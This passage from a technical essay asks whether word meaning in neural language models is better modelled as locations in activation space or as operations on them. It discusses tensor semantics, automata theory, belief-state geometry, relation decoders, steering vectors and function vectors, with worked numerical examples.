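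Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010) avoided this problem by letting grammar determine the shape of each word's array of numbers. A noun is a vector. An adjective takes a noun and yields a noun, so it is a matrix. A transitive verb takes a subject and an object and yields a sentence, so it is a three-way array, or tensor. For the subject d, the verb V and the object c, the jth number for the sentence is

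s_j = the sum of d_i · V_ijk · c_k over all i and k.

The subject and the object occupy different places in V, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" can have different vectors. With 300 numbers for each noun and each sentence, an adjective's array has 90,000 numbers and a transitive verb's has 27 million. Most verbs have too few examples to estimate that many numbers separately.

### Transforming concepts

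Each layer of a transformer applies the same matrices to every token, rather than using a separate matrix for each adjective. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, interpret these maps, and others that the model constructs from the prompt, as transforming concepts. They describe matrix multiplication as a weighted sum of representations, one for each feature of the input. In the fake gun example, the feature "near shoot" has the representation (0.1, 0.5) and "near plastic" has (0, 2), so the result is 10·(0.1, 0.5) + 2·(0, 2) = (1, 9).

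*The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) identifies the concept with the transformation rather than the matrix that specifies it, and allows that the concept may not match any human category. This definition emphasizes the numbers' effect, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing networks, since "toggle" was x → −x in one network and x → 1 − x in another.

In Giunti and Garavaglia's formal semantics, each position in a vector stands for a property. They add the condition that a map on properties must accompany the action on the numbers. Suppose the input has the value 0.9 for "red" and 0.5 for "round". One output position draws on both, with weights of 1 and 0.2 that are both interpreted as "apple-like", so its value is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. A second draws only on "red", with a weight of 2 interpreted as "ripe", so its value is 1.8. The transforming concept is a pair of maps, one taking (0.9, 0.5)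 to (1.0, 1.8) and the other taking (red, round) to (apple-like, ripe).

This condition specifies what an interpretation has to supply, but no trained network could fail it. The rules let the interpreter attach any ordinary property to any ordinary number in a matrix, so the same weights could just as well lead from "red" and "round" to "expensive" and "Belgian". Giving each position its own property is also a problem, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate mixes the positions together without changing the outputs.

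Giunti and Garavaglia's most useful observation is that a transformer builds some of its maps while it runs. They call these dynamic transforming concepts, which the model computes from the current text, and distinguish them from static ones, which training fixes. For example, if two tokens have the keys (3, 1) and (0, 2), an attention head applies the map (x, y) → (3x + y, 2y) to a query. The query (1, 2) then gets the scores 5 and 4. If we leave out a rescaling step, softmax turns these into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, which the head uses to average the tokens' value vectors. If the values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the result is about (7.3, 2.7). Different tokens would supply different keys and values, and so a different map. The number of these prompt-dependent parameters grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, while the number of trained weights stays the same.

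The same vector can be the input to one map and part of the next map. This makes it hard to divide a transformer into points in a space and operations on those points. Giunti and Garavaglia describe the switch from input to parameter as a change of semantic role. In their account, a vector refers to an object while the model processes it as a representation, but not when it serves as a parameter.

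Their analysis of residual connections is less convincing. There the network adds a module's output o to the activation x, and they treat o as the parameter of a map that acts on x, although x + o is the same as o + x. Under their rules, the sum takes its properties from o. If o were all zeros, the activation would stay the same, yet the properties of its positions could change. Neither the activation's location nor the numerical operation would then determine its content.

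### Grindrod's transformer theory

Grindrod asks what theory of meaning a transformer would implement, assuming it interprets the words it receives. On his account, a token's fixed embedding serves as the word's standing meaning, which attention then modifies in context.

Philosophers distinguish two ways in which context can affect meaning. In saturation, context supplies something that a word's standing meaning requires, as with "I" and "that". In modulation, context changes a meaning that was already complete. Grindrod discusses the sentence "The leaves are green", said of a plant whose brown leaves someone has painted green. The sentence may be true on one occasion and false on another, even though "green" doesn't seem to need extra information in the way that "I" does. Attention changes practically every embedding it receives, even if nothing in the embedding marks it as needing context.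 Grindrod concludes that modulation effectively always occurs in a transformer.

He does not infer that words lack standing meanings. In BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, the nearest neighbours of the embedding for "horse" include "horses", "dog" and "cattle". He also cites work by Takahashi and colleagues, who used token embeddings to help predict when a writer uses an expression idiomatically. They expected idiomatic uses to end up farther from the embedding than literal ones. If so, the size of the change that context makes is informative.

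This view also partly fits words with several senses. "Book" can mean a physical object or its text, and on Grindrod's account its possible readings fill a region that the model reaches from one starting point. He cites Nair and colleagues, who found that distances between senses in BERT correlate with people's judgements of how closely the senses are related. But the model treats unrelated senses in the same way. The neighbours of "rock" include both "stone" and "punk", so a single embedding covers both the geological and musical senses.

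Grindrod's theory therefore combines locations with operations, and it reverses the roles of context and expression in dynamic semantics. For Veltman, the context is the state and the sentence operates on it, whereas for Grindrod, the word's embedding is the starting state and the context determines the operation. Each token in a transformer has both roles at once, since other tokens' keys act on its query, and its own key and value can act on other tokens.

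A change in an activation may not be a change in meaning. Grindrod points out that the activations for "Birds fly" differ depending on whether "London is the capital of England" comes before it, although the sentence seems to mean the same in both cases. A theory needs a rule for ignoring such differences, whether it uses activations or the operations that produce them.

### What operations explain

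Function words best support the operation account. "Not" has no single region, but Veltman defines it with one rule, which removes from the state whatever the rest of the sentence would have kept. "Not" takes another update and turns it into a new one, so it can't act on a state by itself. The operation account must therefore include operations on operations as well as on states, just as the tensor models give different shapes to words of different grammatical types.

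Composition is the other main advantage of treating meaning as an operation. The regions for "French" and "dog" can overlap in a region for "French dog", but this method fails for "fake gun", because a fake gun is not a gun and so the regions for "fake" and "gun" don't overlap. A matrix for "fake" represents the adjective's meaning and also determines how it combines with a noun. This is an advantage only if trained networks combine their operations this way, which has to be established by measurements inside language models.

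The effect of context on a word is weaker evidence for the operation account. Someone who thinks meanings are locations can say that "green" has a different location when it describes the painted leaves than when it describes ordinary leaves, and that later layers may depend only on that location. The operation account also explains why the location changes as it does, and it can predict the word's location in a new context if the same operation applies there. Without such a prediction, saying that the context transformed the word only redescribes the two locations.

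### Nouns, synonyms and samples

The most common objection is that names and nouns seem to be the things that operations act on, as "fake" acts on "gun". Most of the theories in this section treat them this way. Baroni and Zamparelli use vectors for nouns, and Giunti and Garavaglia's vectors refer to objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even dynamic predicate logic takes the meaning of "horse" as given.

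One reply is that nouns can be operations too. "Horse" can be a test that passes a register only if it contains a horse, and a name can be an instruction to put a particular person in a register. This is consistent, but the test depends on which things are horses, and the instruction always produces the same value. In both cases a set or a place already contains all the information, as with "set on". The encyclopedia describes a general method for turning any static meaning into a test, so being able to rewrite nouns as operations is no evidence that a network treats them that way. A better reply is that a noun in a transformer also affects the tokens around it. If "gun" helps determine what the model does with "loaded", that effect is part of how the model uses "gun", whatever its location.

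Another objection is that the standard of sameness is too strict. The four possible worlds allow only sixteen information states, so one can check that "It is raining" and "It is not the case that it is not raining" have the same effect in every state. A network has vastly more possible states, many of which no text would produce. "Big" and "large" almost certainly have slightly different effects in most of these states. If sameness required perfect agreement, a network would have practically no synonyms.

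Treating operations as equivalent when they differ only slightly doesn't by itself define equivalence classes, because closeness isn't transitive for operations or for activations. Comparing only a categorical outcome, such as which word the model predicts next, avoids this problem. Assigning each operation to the nearest of several reference operations, as prototype theory does with points, would also work, but it requires a distance between operations.

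If researchers compare transformations only on states they have observed, the result depends on their sample. If they studied "fake" only with flowers and similar nouns, whose vectors have the form (0, y), they would find that it always doubles the vector, and they couldn't distinguish F from the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 2]], which doubles everything. A single test on "gun" would distinguish them, since F gives (1, 9) and doubling gives (20, 4).

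How well a sample identifies an operation depends on what else is known about the operation. If it is linear, a small but varied sample is enough. In 300 dimensions, for example, 300 linearly independent vectors would do. The layers of a transformer are not linear as a whole, so two of their operations can agree on every text in a large collection and still differ on the next one. The location account has a similar problem, because a region boundary fitted to one set of texts may be wrong for another.

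## When the two accounts are equivalent and when they differ

Whether two operations have the same effect depends on the states they are applied to. Those states also determine whether one can translate between the location account and the operation account. If every operation can be identified by where it leads from one starting state, states and operations correspond one to one. Otherwise, some operations have no unique corresponding state. It helps to separate four uses of "equivalence class" first, because only one belongs to the operation account.

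### Four kinds of equivalence class

| Members of the class | When two members count as the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | an irrelevant change turns one into the other | photographs of one cup in different light |
| encodings | an invertible recoding turns one into the other | the energy of a particle and twice its energy |
| histories | every continuation has the same outcome | "toggle" and "set on", if the switch starts off |
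| operations | they have the same effect on every state in a specified set | x → −x and x → −x³, for the states +1 and −1 |

In *Visual Language Hypothesis*, Li groups images that differ only by "nuisance" transformations, such as changes of viewpoint or lighting. A content is then a class of images, and the transformations only determine which images belong together. Li models these transformations as a group, so combining any of them gives another nuisance transformation. This is a strong assumption, because small irrelevant changes can add up to a relevant one. For example, a slight tilt doesn't change which digit a picture shows, but enough of them turn a 6 into a 9.

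Reparameterisation gave one example of a class of encodings, in which different coordinates compute the same function. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, use a similar class to find out what a single unit has learned. They trained networks to recognise whether two measurements came from the same trajectory of a particle, then searched for a simple formula equivalent to the unit's output. For a particle with position x and velocity v, whose energy was ½v² + ½x², the search returned v² + x². This is twice the energy, which serves just as well because each quantity determines the other. But the researcher, not the network, does the recoding from one to the other.

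Classes of histories are closest to the location account, because a network can use one state for two histories that have the same future. Only classes of operations have transformations as members, which the operation account requires.

### States as classes of operations

A group of operations includes doing nothing, any two of its operations done in a row, and, for each operation, one that undoes it. The group acts transitively on a set of states if its operations can lead from any state to any other. In that case, one can replace every state with a class of operations.

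To see why, choose a starting state s, and for each state x let C(x) be the set of all operations that lead from s to x. Every operation leads from s to exactly one state, so it belongs to exactly one of these sets. None of the sets is empty, because the group acts transitively. The states and the sets therefore correspond one to one.

All the sets also have the same size. Let H be the set of operations that leave s where it is, called the stabiliser of s, and let g be an operation that leads from s to x. If k also leads from s to x, then doing k and undoing g returns to s, so the combination belongs to H. Every operation in C(x) is therefore some member of H followed by g, and different members of H give different operations. For a finite group, this gives the orbit-stabiliser theorem for transitive actions:

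number of operations = number of states × number of operations in H.

A clock face has twelve positions. The twelve operations "no hours later", "one hour later" and so on up to "eleven hours later" form a group, and only "no hours later" leaves 12 where it is. If we start at 12, "3 o'clock" therefore corresponds only to "three hours later", whereas if we start at 6 it corresponds to "nine hours later". Each position matches exactly one operation once we choose a start, but neither the position nor the operation determines that choice.

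The correspondence is looser in a larger group. If we also allow mirror reflections of the clock face, there are 24 operations. The reflection that swaps 12 and 3 now belongs to the same class as "three hours later", since both lead from 12 to 3. But the two operations have the same effect only on 12 and 6. From 1, for example, "three hours later" leads to 4 and the reflection leads to 2. The position "3 o'clock" still corresponds to a class of operations, but they are equivalent under the operation account only if the specified set of states contains no positions other than 12 and 6.

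A network can use the exact correspondence. *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (Chung, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that represents both states and actions as lists of angles. To predict the result of an action, the model adds the action's angles to the state's angles, as one adds hours on a clock. After training on 80% of the combinations of position and move in a grid of 100 squares, it predicted the next square correctly for 87.5% of the remaining combinations, while three ordinary networks reached at most 1.25%.

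Across 20 consecutive moves, the model's accuracy fell to 34.6%. It rose to 61.4% when Chung and colleagues replaced the prediction with the nearest known state every two steps, so this model of operations also benefits from well-separated locations. The results show that the structure is useful when researchers build it in, but they don't show that ordinary training produces it. The model also cannot represent operations whose order matters, such as "set on" and "toggle", because adding angles gives the same result in either order.

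Many operations don't form a group because they can't be undone. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) includes the example of an agent on a line segment, where a step beyond either end has no effect. If the positions run from 0 to 4, a step right from either 3 or 4 ends at 4, so no operation can recover the earlier position. A rotation of a colour's hue can be undone, but *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* points out that changes of saturation can clip, which merges different colours.

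### Two states and four operations

The light switch is the smallest example in which the translation fails. It has two states but four operations, so they cannot correspond one to one. If the switch starts off, "toggle" and "set on" both turn it on, while "leave" and "set off" both keep it off. If it starts on, "toggle" turns it off but "set on" leaves it on. Knowing where an operation leads from "off" is therefore not enough to identify it.

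Some operations, such as toggling, cannot be represented by a fixed vector that the network adds to its state. Let the state for "off" be a vector a and the state for "on" be a different vector b. To toggle from off to on, the added vector v must equal b − a. To toggle back, the same v must equal a − b. Then v = −v, so v is zero and a equals b, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. In the one-number network, for example, adding 2 takes −1 to +1 but takes +1 to +3. The map x → −x works from both states, and in any number of dimensions the affine map h → −h + (a + b) does too.

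Adding a fixed vector cannot perform "set on" or "set off" either, because each operation has to move one state and leave the other unchanged. Adding vectors can still be useful in a network, but a vector that has the right effect from one state may have the wrong effect from another.

The gap grows quickly with the number of states. A set of n states has nⁿ maps to itself, because each state can go to any of the n. Three states have 27 maps, and twelve states have almost nine trillion, of which the clock uses only twelve. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) calls the set of all these maps the full transformation monoid. A monoid is like a group, except that its operations need not be reversible.

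A defender of locations can still give every operation a place by using a larger space. For the switch, we can describe an operation by two numbers, its result from "off" and its result from "on":

| Operation | Result from −1 (off) | Result from +1 (on) | Place in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | −1 | +1 | (−1, +1) |
| toggle | +1 | −1 | (+1, −1) |
| set on | +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) |
| set off | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |

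The four operations are now the corners of a square. If we start at the corner for "leave", each operation leads to its own corner, so corners and operations again correspond one to one. The same construction works for any monoid, because its operations can serve as the states. Mathematically, a location can therefore always stand for an operation, but whether a particular network has such a space remains open.

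A network needs such a space for some tasks. Suppose a story describes several commands to a switch and reveals only at the end that the switch was initially on. Until then, the network doesn't have the information it needs to track the switch's position. It must store the combined operation instead, which requires four memory states rather than two. In this case, the network's memory is best described as a set of locations that represent operations.

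### Histories, words and the Myhill–Nerode theorem

Formal language theory makes the relation between states and operations exact. A formal language is a set of strings. For example, let L be the set of all command sequences that leave the switch on if it starts off. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the string uw is in L exactly when vw is.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s, states that a machine with finitely many states can recognise a language if and only if there are finitely many such classes. The smallest machine has one state for each class. The argument for this has two parts:

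1. If a machine is in the same state after two histories, it must treat all continuations alike, so the histories are equivalent. A machine therefore needs at least one state for each class.
2. One state for each class is also enough. If two histories are equivalent, they remain equivalent after the same next symbol, so each symbol determines a map from classes to classes. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) calls a relation with this property a right congruence.

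*Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) adds that the smallest machine for a given language is unique except for the names of its states. The theorem thus determines which states that machine must have, but it doesn't give them positions in a space or distances from one another.

The theorem's classes describe what a machine has to remember after reading a string. To describe what a word contributes, we also have to vary what comes before it. Two strings u and v are equivalent in this stricter sense if each can replace the other in every context, meaning that for all strings x and y, xuy is in L if and only if xvy is. These classes form the syntactic monoid of the language, where composing two classes means concatenating a string from each.

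| Strings | As histories of a switch that starts off | As parts of any sequence |
|---|---|---|
| "toggle, toggle" and no command | equivalent | equivalent |
| "set on, toggle" and "set off" | equivalent | equivalent |
| "toggle" and "set on" | equivalent | different after "set on" |
| "set off" and no command | equivalent | different after "set on" |

The language L has two classes of histories, which are the switch's two states, and four classes of interchangeable strings, which are its four operations. The classes of strings must match the operations. In any context, x brings the smallest machine to some state, u or v acts on that state, and y is then read from the state that results. If u and v have the same effect on every state, no context can distinguish them. If they have different effects on some state, some x reaches that state, and some y distinguishes the two resulting states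 because they are different classes of histories.

The region account therefore applies to histories, which correspond to states that a network can represent as locations, and the transformation account applies to words, which correspond to operations on those states. States and operations are not quite symmetrical, because one can work out every reachable state from the operations and the starting state, but one cannot tell from the two states alone whether the available commands include "toggle" or only "set on" and "set off".

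How finely the syntactic monoid distinguishes words depends on the chosen language L. If L contains all grammatical English sentences, "cat" and "dog" can replace each other in almost every context, so their classes capture little besides grammar. If two words counted as equivalent only when swapping them left the probability of every later word unchanged, there would be almost no synonyms. Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes matter before the theory can define a word's meaning as an operation.

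### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network fits this theory directly, because each input symbol x determines a map f_x from states to states. Composing these maps gives the network's transition monoid, which contains the effect of every possible string. Nowak and colleagues explain that this monoid must contain the structure of the language's syntactic monoid, possibly with extra operations and finer distinctions. For example, a network's state might also record how long ago someone last touched the switch. The readout determines which of these distinctions affect the answer.

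Trained networks match the minimal machine only roughly. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) reports that, in recurrent networks trained to recognise formal languages, a linear decoder identified small groups of the machine's states well, but not the individual states. The networks either did not learn the finer distinctions or represented them in a way that the linear decoder could not detect. In both cases, the classes that the theorem requires were not all simple linear regions.

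A network's arithmetic also affects which operations it can perform. Diagonal state-space models, a type of recurrent model, update each number in the state by multiplying it by a factor and adding another number. If the factor is never negative, the update can't reverse the order of two values, so it can't swap −1 and +1. Nowak and colleagues prove that in floating-point arithmetic (the usual way for computers to approximate real numbers), such models cannot implement a counter with an even cycle length, including a toggle, whose cycle length is two.

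However, the same design can implement every even-length counter with unsigned integers, which can wrap around when they become too large. With a single binary digit, adding 1 takes 0 to 1 and 1 back to 0, so a fixed addition performs a toggle. The earlier proof that no added vector can do this assumed ordinary arithmetic, in which only zero equals its own negative.

A transformer's state must also cover earlier tokens, whose keys and values the model stores. The complete store is a sufficient state, but it may contain distinctions that attention can never use. For a fixed query, an attention head sums the weights of the earlier tokens, sums their values multiplied by those weights, and divides the second sum by the first. If two tokens have weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 2, the sums are 4 and 16, and the output is 4. Reversing the order of the stored keys and values changes the store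 but not the sums.

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, define the state of an attention head as its running totals for every possible query. Each new token adds to these totals. They prove that if two histories lead to the same state, the head produces the same outputs for every continuation. This brings a transformer close to the Myhill–Nerode picture, in which a state represents a class of histories and a token represents an operation on states. But the state covers every query that might come later, so it is very different from the single activation in most studies of directions and regions.

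Nowak and colleagues also prove that a transformer of any depth or width cannot compute whether a sequence of arbitrary length contains an odd number of toggles, assuming that it has fixed finite precision, adds from left to right and receives no information about the positions of tokens. Under these assumptions, repeating the same input eventually stops changing the model's state, just as a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 1 back to 1,000. The switch's state, however, changes with every toggle.

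A transformer can still handle every sequence up to some length, so a correct answer after ten commands is no evidence that the model applies a reusable "toggle" operation to a stored state. Most language models also receive information about position, so the proof doesn't cover them. But if the same word enters the network differently at different positions, it no longer determines one fixed map on states. An operation account then has to include position in the state or explain why several maps count as the same operation.

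### Belief states

Language models predict probabilities rather than sorting strings into two groups. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, extends the idea of equivalent histories to this case. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes the theory's canonical states as classes of sequences that give the same probabilities for all future tokens.

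One can calculate these states if the data come from a known hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and produces a token at each step. A belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. In an example from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the data repeat a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has these beliefs:

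| Tokens seen | Due next: fixed 0 | Due next: fixed 1 | Due next: random digit | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The histories "1, 0, 0" and "1, 1, 0" both make it certain that a fixed 1 comes next, so they have the same belief state and the same future. The empty history and "1, 0" both give a 50% chance that the next token is 0, but they are not equivalent. If the next token is 1, the chance that a 0 follows it is 2/3 for the empty history and 1/2 for "1, 0". Distinguishing them can therefore help a model even if it is trained only to predict the next token.

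Each token also acts as an operation on beliefs. If η is the current belief and T^(x) is the matrix of probabilities for producing token x and moving between hidden states, the new belief is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)·1),

where 1 stands for a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The belief is a location and the update is an operation, and the theory predicts both.

Shai and colleagues tested the prediction about locations. They trained small transformers on data from hidden Markov models and used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the residual stream. For a process with three hidden states, the beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and they found the same pattern in a plane within the 64-dimensional activations. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the pairing of activations and beliefs.

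A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the projected activations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This is good evidence that the model grouped histories by more than their next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues found this pattern only when they combined the activations from all layers, not in any single layer. On the location account, the site that represents a belief in this model must therefore include every layer.

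These locations can also show how similar two beliefs are, whereas an equivalence relation only specifies whether two histories are equivalent. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* argues that computational mechanics alone does not predict how a model generalises to sequences missing from its training data. It hypothesises that transformers represent similar canonical states in similar ways. If so, the equivalence classes determine which histories a model must distinguish, while the geometry helps explain how it handles new sequences.

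These tests are unusually precise for artificial processes because, as *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out, researchers can calculate the beliefs and the update exactly, then check whether the network has learned them. The result is less clear in text that resembles ordinary writing. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (August 2026) tested this with a hidden variable that had eight states. Beliefs decoded from the best layer predicted the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. Guessing the state from the decoded beliefs was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

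In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models. They gave the models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, processes the language models had not been trained on. They then trained linear probes on activations near the end of the sequences, after the predictions had stopped improving. The best layer for each process and model reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. In the third family, a linear probe could not separate the two, and in the fourth the results were mixed.

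Part of a high probe score reflects simpler structure, since probes also recovered much of the belief information from sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. The interventions are stronger evidence. Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations at the last ten tokens with the points for a different sequence of beliefs. In the last third of the layers, this moved the model's prediction close to the correct one for the new belief, while inserting random beliefs did not.

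Balcells and colleagues also tried steering the models by adding the difference between the point for the target belief and the point for the current one. The added vector thus depended on the model's current state, as it must for the switch, where toggling requires +2 from "off" and −2 from "on". The models clearly use these locations to predict the next token. Balcells and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the part of a belief that matters only for later tokens affects later predictions, even though that part distinguishes a class of histories from a next-token prediction.

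The prediction about operations has less support. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their models update beliefs by the formula above, and Balcells and colleagues inserted complete sequences of beliefs instead of changing one belief and following its updates. A transformer can use all earlier tokens, so it could calculate each new belief from them without applying an operation to the previous belief.

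## Operations found inside language models

Researchers have found several candidate operations in language models trained on ordinary text. The simplest is the word offset, such as the vector from "king" to "queen", which is both a direction and an operation.

### Word offsets and steering

Suppose "man" lies at (1, 0), "woman" at (1, 1), "king" at (3, 0.2) and "queen" at (3.1, 1.1). The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 1), and adding it to "king" gives (3, 1.2), which is close to "queen". An analogy test checks whether the expected answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

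Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on early analogy tests but fell below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark from 2016. A fixed offset therefore describes some relations well and many others badly. It cannot describe "opposite of", because the same offset would have to lead from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" back to "hot".

Steering applies the same operation while a language model is running. In 2023, for example, Turner and colleagues added vectors to shift several models from negative to positive sentiment. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2024 analysis by Park and colleagues, who separated three claims: the differences between matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable inner product unifies these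 claims, but only at the last layer. At that layer, the direction a probe reads and the vector added to change the concept can be two descriptions of the same structure.

### Context as a displacement

Hu and colleagues tested whether context moves every word by the same vector, as an offset does. They used about 1,000 words and 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured each word's displacement from a neutral prompt to prompts about its category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations and general knowledge. The leading direction explained only 7–15% of the variance in these displacements, so a prompt about sensory properties does not just add one "sensory" vector to every word.

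Some of the variation is systematic. In the four models with reported correlations, words with many close neighbours in an older set of embeddings moved less (rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and more concrete words moved in directions closer to the average (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are consistent but modest. Even the strongest, −0.41, accounts for only about 17% of the variation in ranks.

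Hu and colleagues then used displacements in one model to predict displacements in another. Suppose that in Qwen2.5 7B, "violin" moves much as "cello" does (similarity 0.9) and very differently from "justice" (0.1). If "cello" moves by (2, 0) in Llama 3.1 8B and "justice" by (0, 2), the prediction for "violin" in Llama is the weighted average, (1.8, 0.2). In all three target models, this method used 80% of the words as references and predicted the lengths and directions of the remaining displacements better than shuffled weights or random noise did. *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models*, an abstract of closely related work, reports that removing the shared structure makes the predictions worse.

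This is good evidence that different models share a pattern of displacements. It is weaker evidence for a shared operation, because the prediction for "violin" relies on how "violin" itself moved in the other model. If the context applied one map to activations, the starting activation in Llama should be enough to predict the displacement. The prompts also differ in wording and length, so part of the average displacement may be unrelated to meaning. This affects the measure of direction less, because that measure subtracts the average.

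*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to think that displacements carry information about meaning. Lists of examples of the same unstated concept produced more similar displacements than lists of examples of different concepts, even though the lists shared no tokens.

### Relation decoders

An affine map, h → Wh + b, can move each word differently and still be a single operation. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps between the subject and object of a relation, such as "plays the instrument", which leads from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Their method has six steps:

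1. Give the model the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Record s, the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a chosen layer, and o, the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet".
2. Treat the computation that leads from s to o as a function F, with the rest of the prompt fixed.
3. Calculate the Jacobian W, a table of slopes that gives how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly.
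4. Set b = F(s) − Ws, so that Ws + b equals o for this subject.
5. Do the same for eight subjects and average the results.
6. Multiply W by a constant greater than 1, because the slopes underestimate how far o moves.

At s = 3, the function F(s) = s² has slope W = 6, and b = 9 − 18 = −9. The approximation 6s − 9 gives 9.6 at s = 3.1, close to the true value of 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that this kind of approximation requires only that the function have a derivative. W and b can therefore be found even when the relation isn't linear, so the evidence for a linear relation is their success on new subjects.

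Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They measured a decoder's faithfulness by how often it led to the same next token as the full model for new subjects. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. The decoders also did better than adding a fixed vector to s, so an offset alone does not fully capture these relations. For the relation between a company and its CEO, however, no method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

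They also inverted the decoders to change the model's answers. To make it say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the output activation o′ for the guitarist Cat Stevens and added W⁻¹(o′ − o) to s, where W⁻¹ is an approximate inverse of W. For the relations they plotted, this worked about as well as replacing s with the activation for Cat Stevens. The later layers therefore respond to changes in s roughly as the decoder predicts.

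A decoder can also recover an answer that the model does not give. Hernandez and colleagues used 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, before asking for the fact. GPT-J's top answer was correct in 2% of cases, while the decoder's, when applied to the last mention of the subject, was correct in 54%. The location of "England" can therefore still support the operation "capital of" when the model's output is wrong.

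On the operation account, faithfulness tests whether two maps are equivalent, meaning that they produce the same next token for every state in a specified set. A decoder with 60% faithfulness approximates the model's operation but does not belong to the same equivalence class. The result also depends on how faithfulness is defined. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the share of correct objects, not as agreement with the model. The two definitions coincide only if researchers first discard the facts that the model gets wrong, as Hernandez and colleagues did.

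Hernandez and colleagues suggested that some relations lack a simple operation because they have too many possible answers, such as the names of people. A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues points to training data instead. According to Lee and colleagues, the study found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs such as companies and CEOs. If so, whether a relation has a simple operation depends partly on how often it appears in the training data.

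### Task vectors and function vectors

A relation decoder is a map that researchers calculate from outside the model. Language models also seem to construct something like an operation themselves when a prompt contains examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow" without any change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, separated the task from the question. They replaced "Corn" with an irrelevant word, "Plum", and recorded the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer, which is the task vector. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the task vector. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples, compared with 10–20% for the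 question alone.

The vector could override the examples in the prompt. In one test, the prompt demonstrated the past tense, but the inserted vector came from examples of the "-ing" form, and the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the prompt demonstrated the next letter and the vector was for capital letters, the model gave the capital letter 77% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, located the attention heads that carry this information:

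1. For each task, run prompts with correct examples and average every head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Keep the heads with the largest effect across tasks. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads.
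4. Add up the average outputs of these heads for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.
5. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The following accuracies are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French. They cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

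| Model | Question alone | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the French vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' as "tous les jours". Across five sentence templates, the antonym vector raised the model's accuracy from at most 3% to between 46% and 68%.

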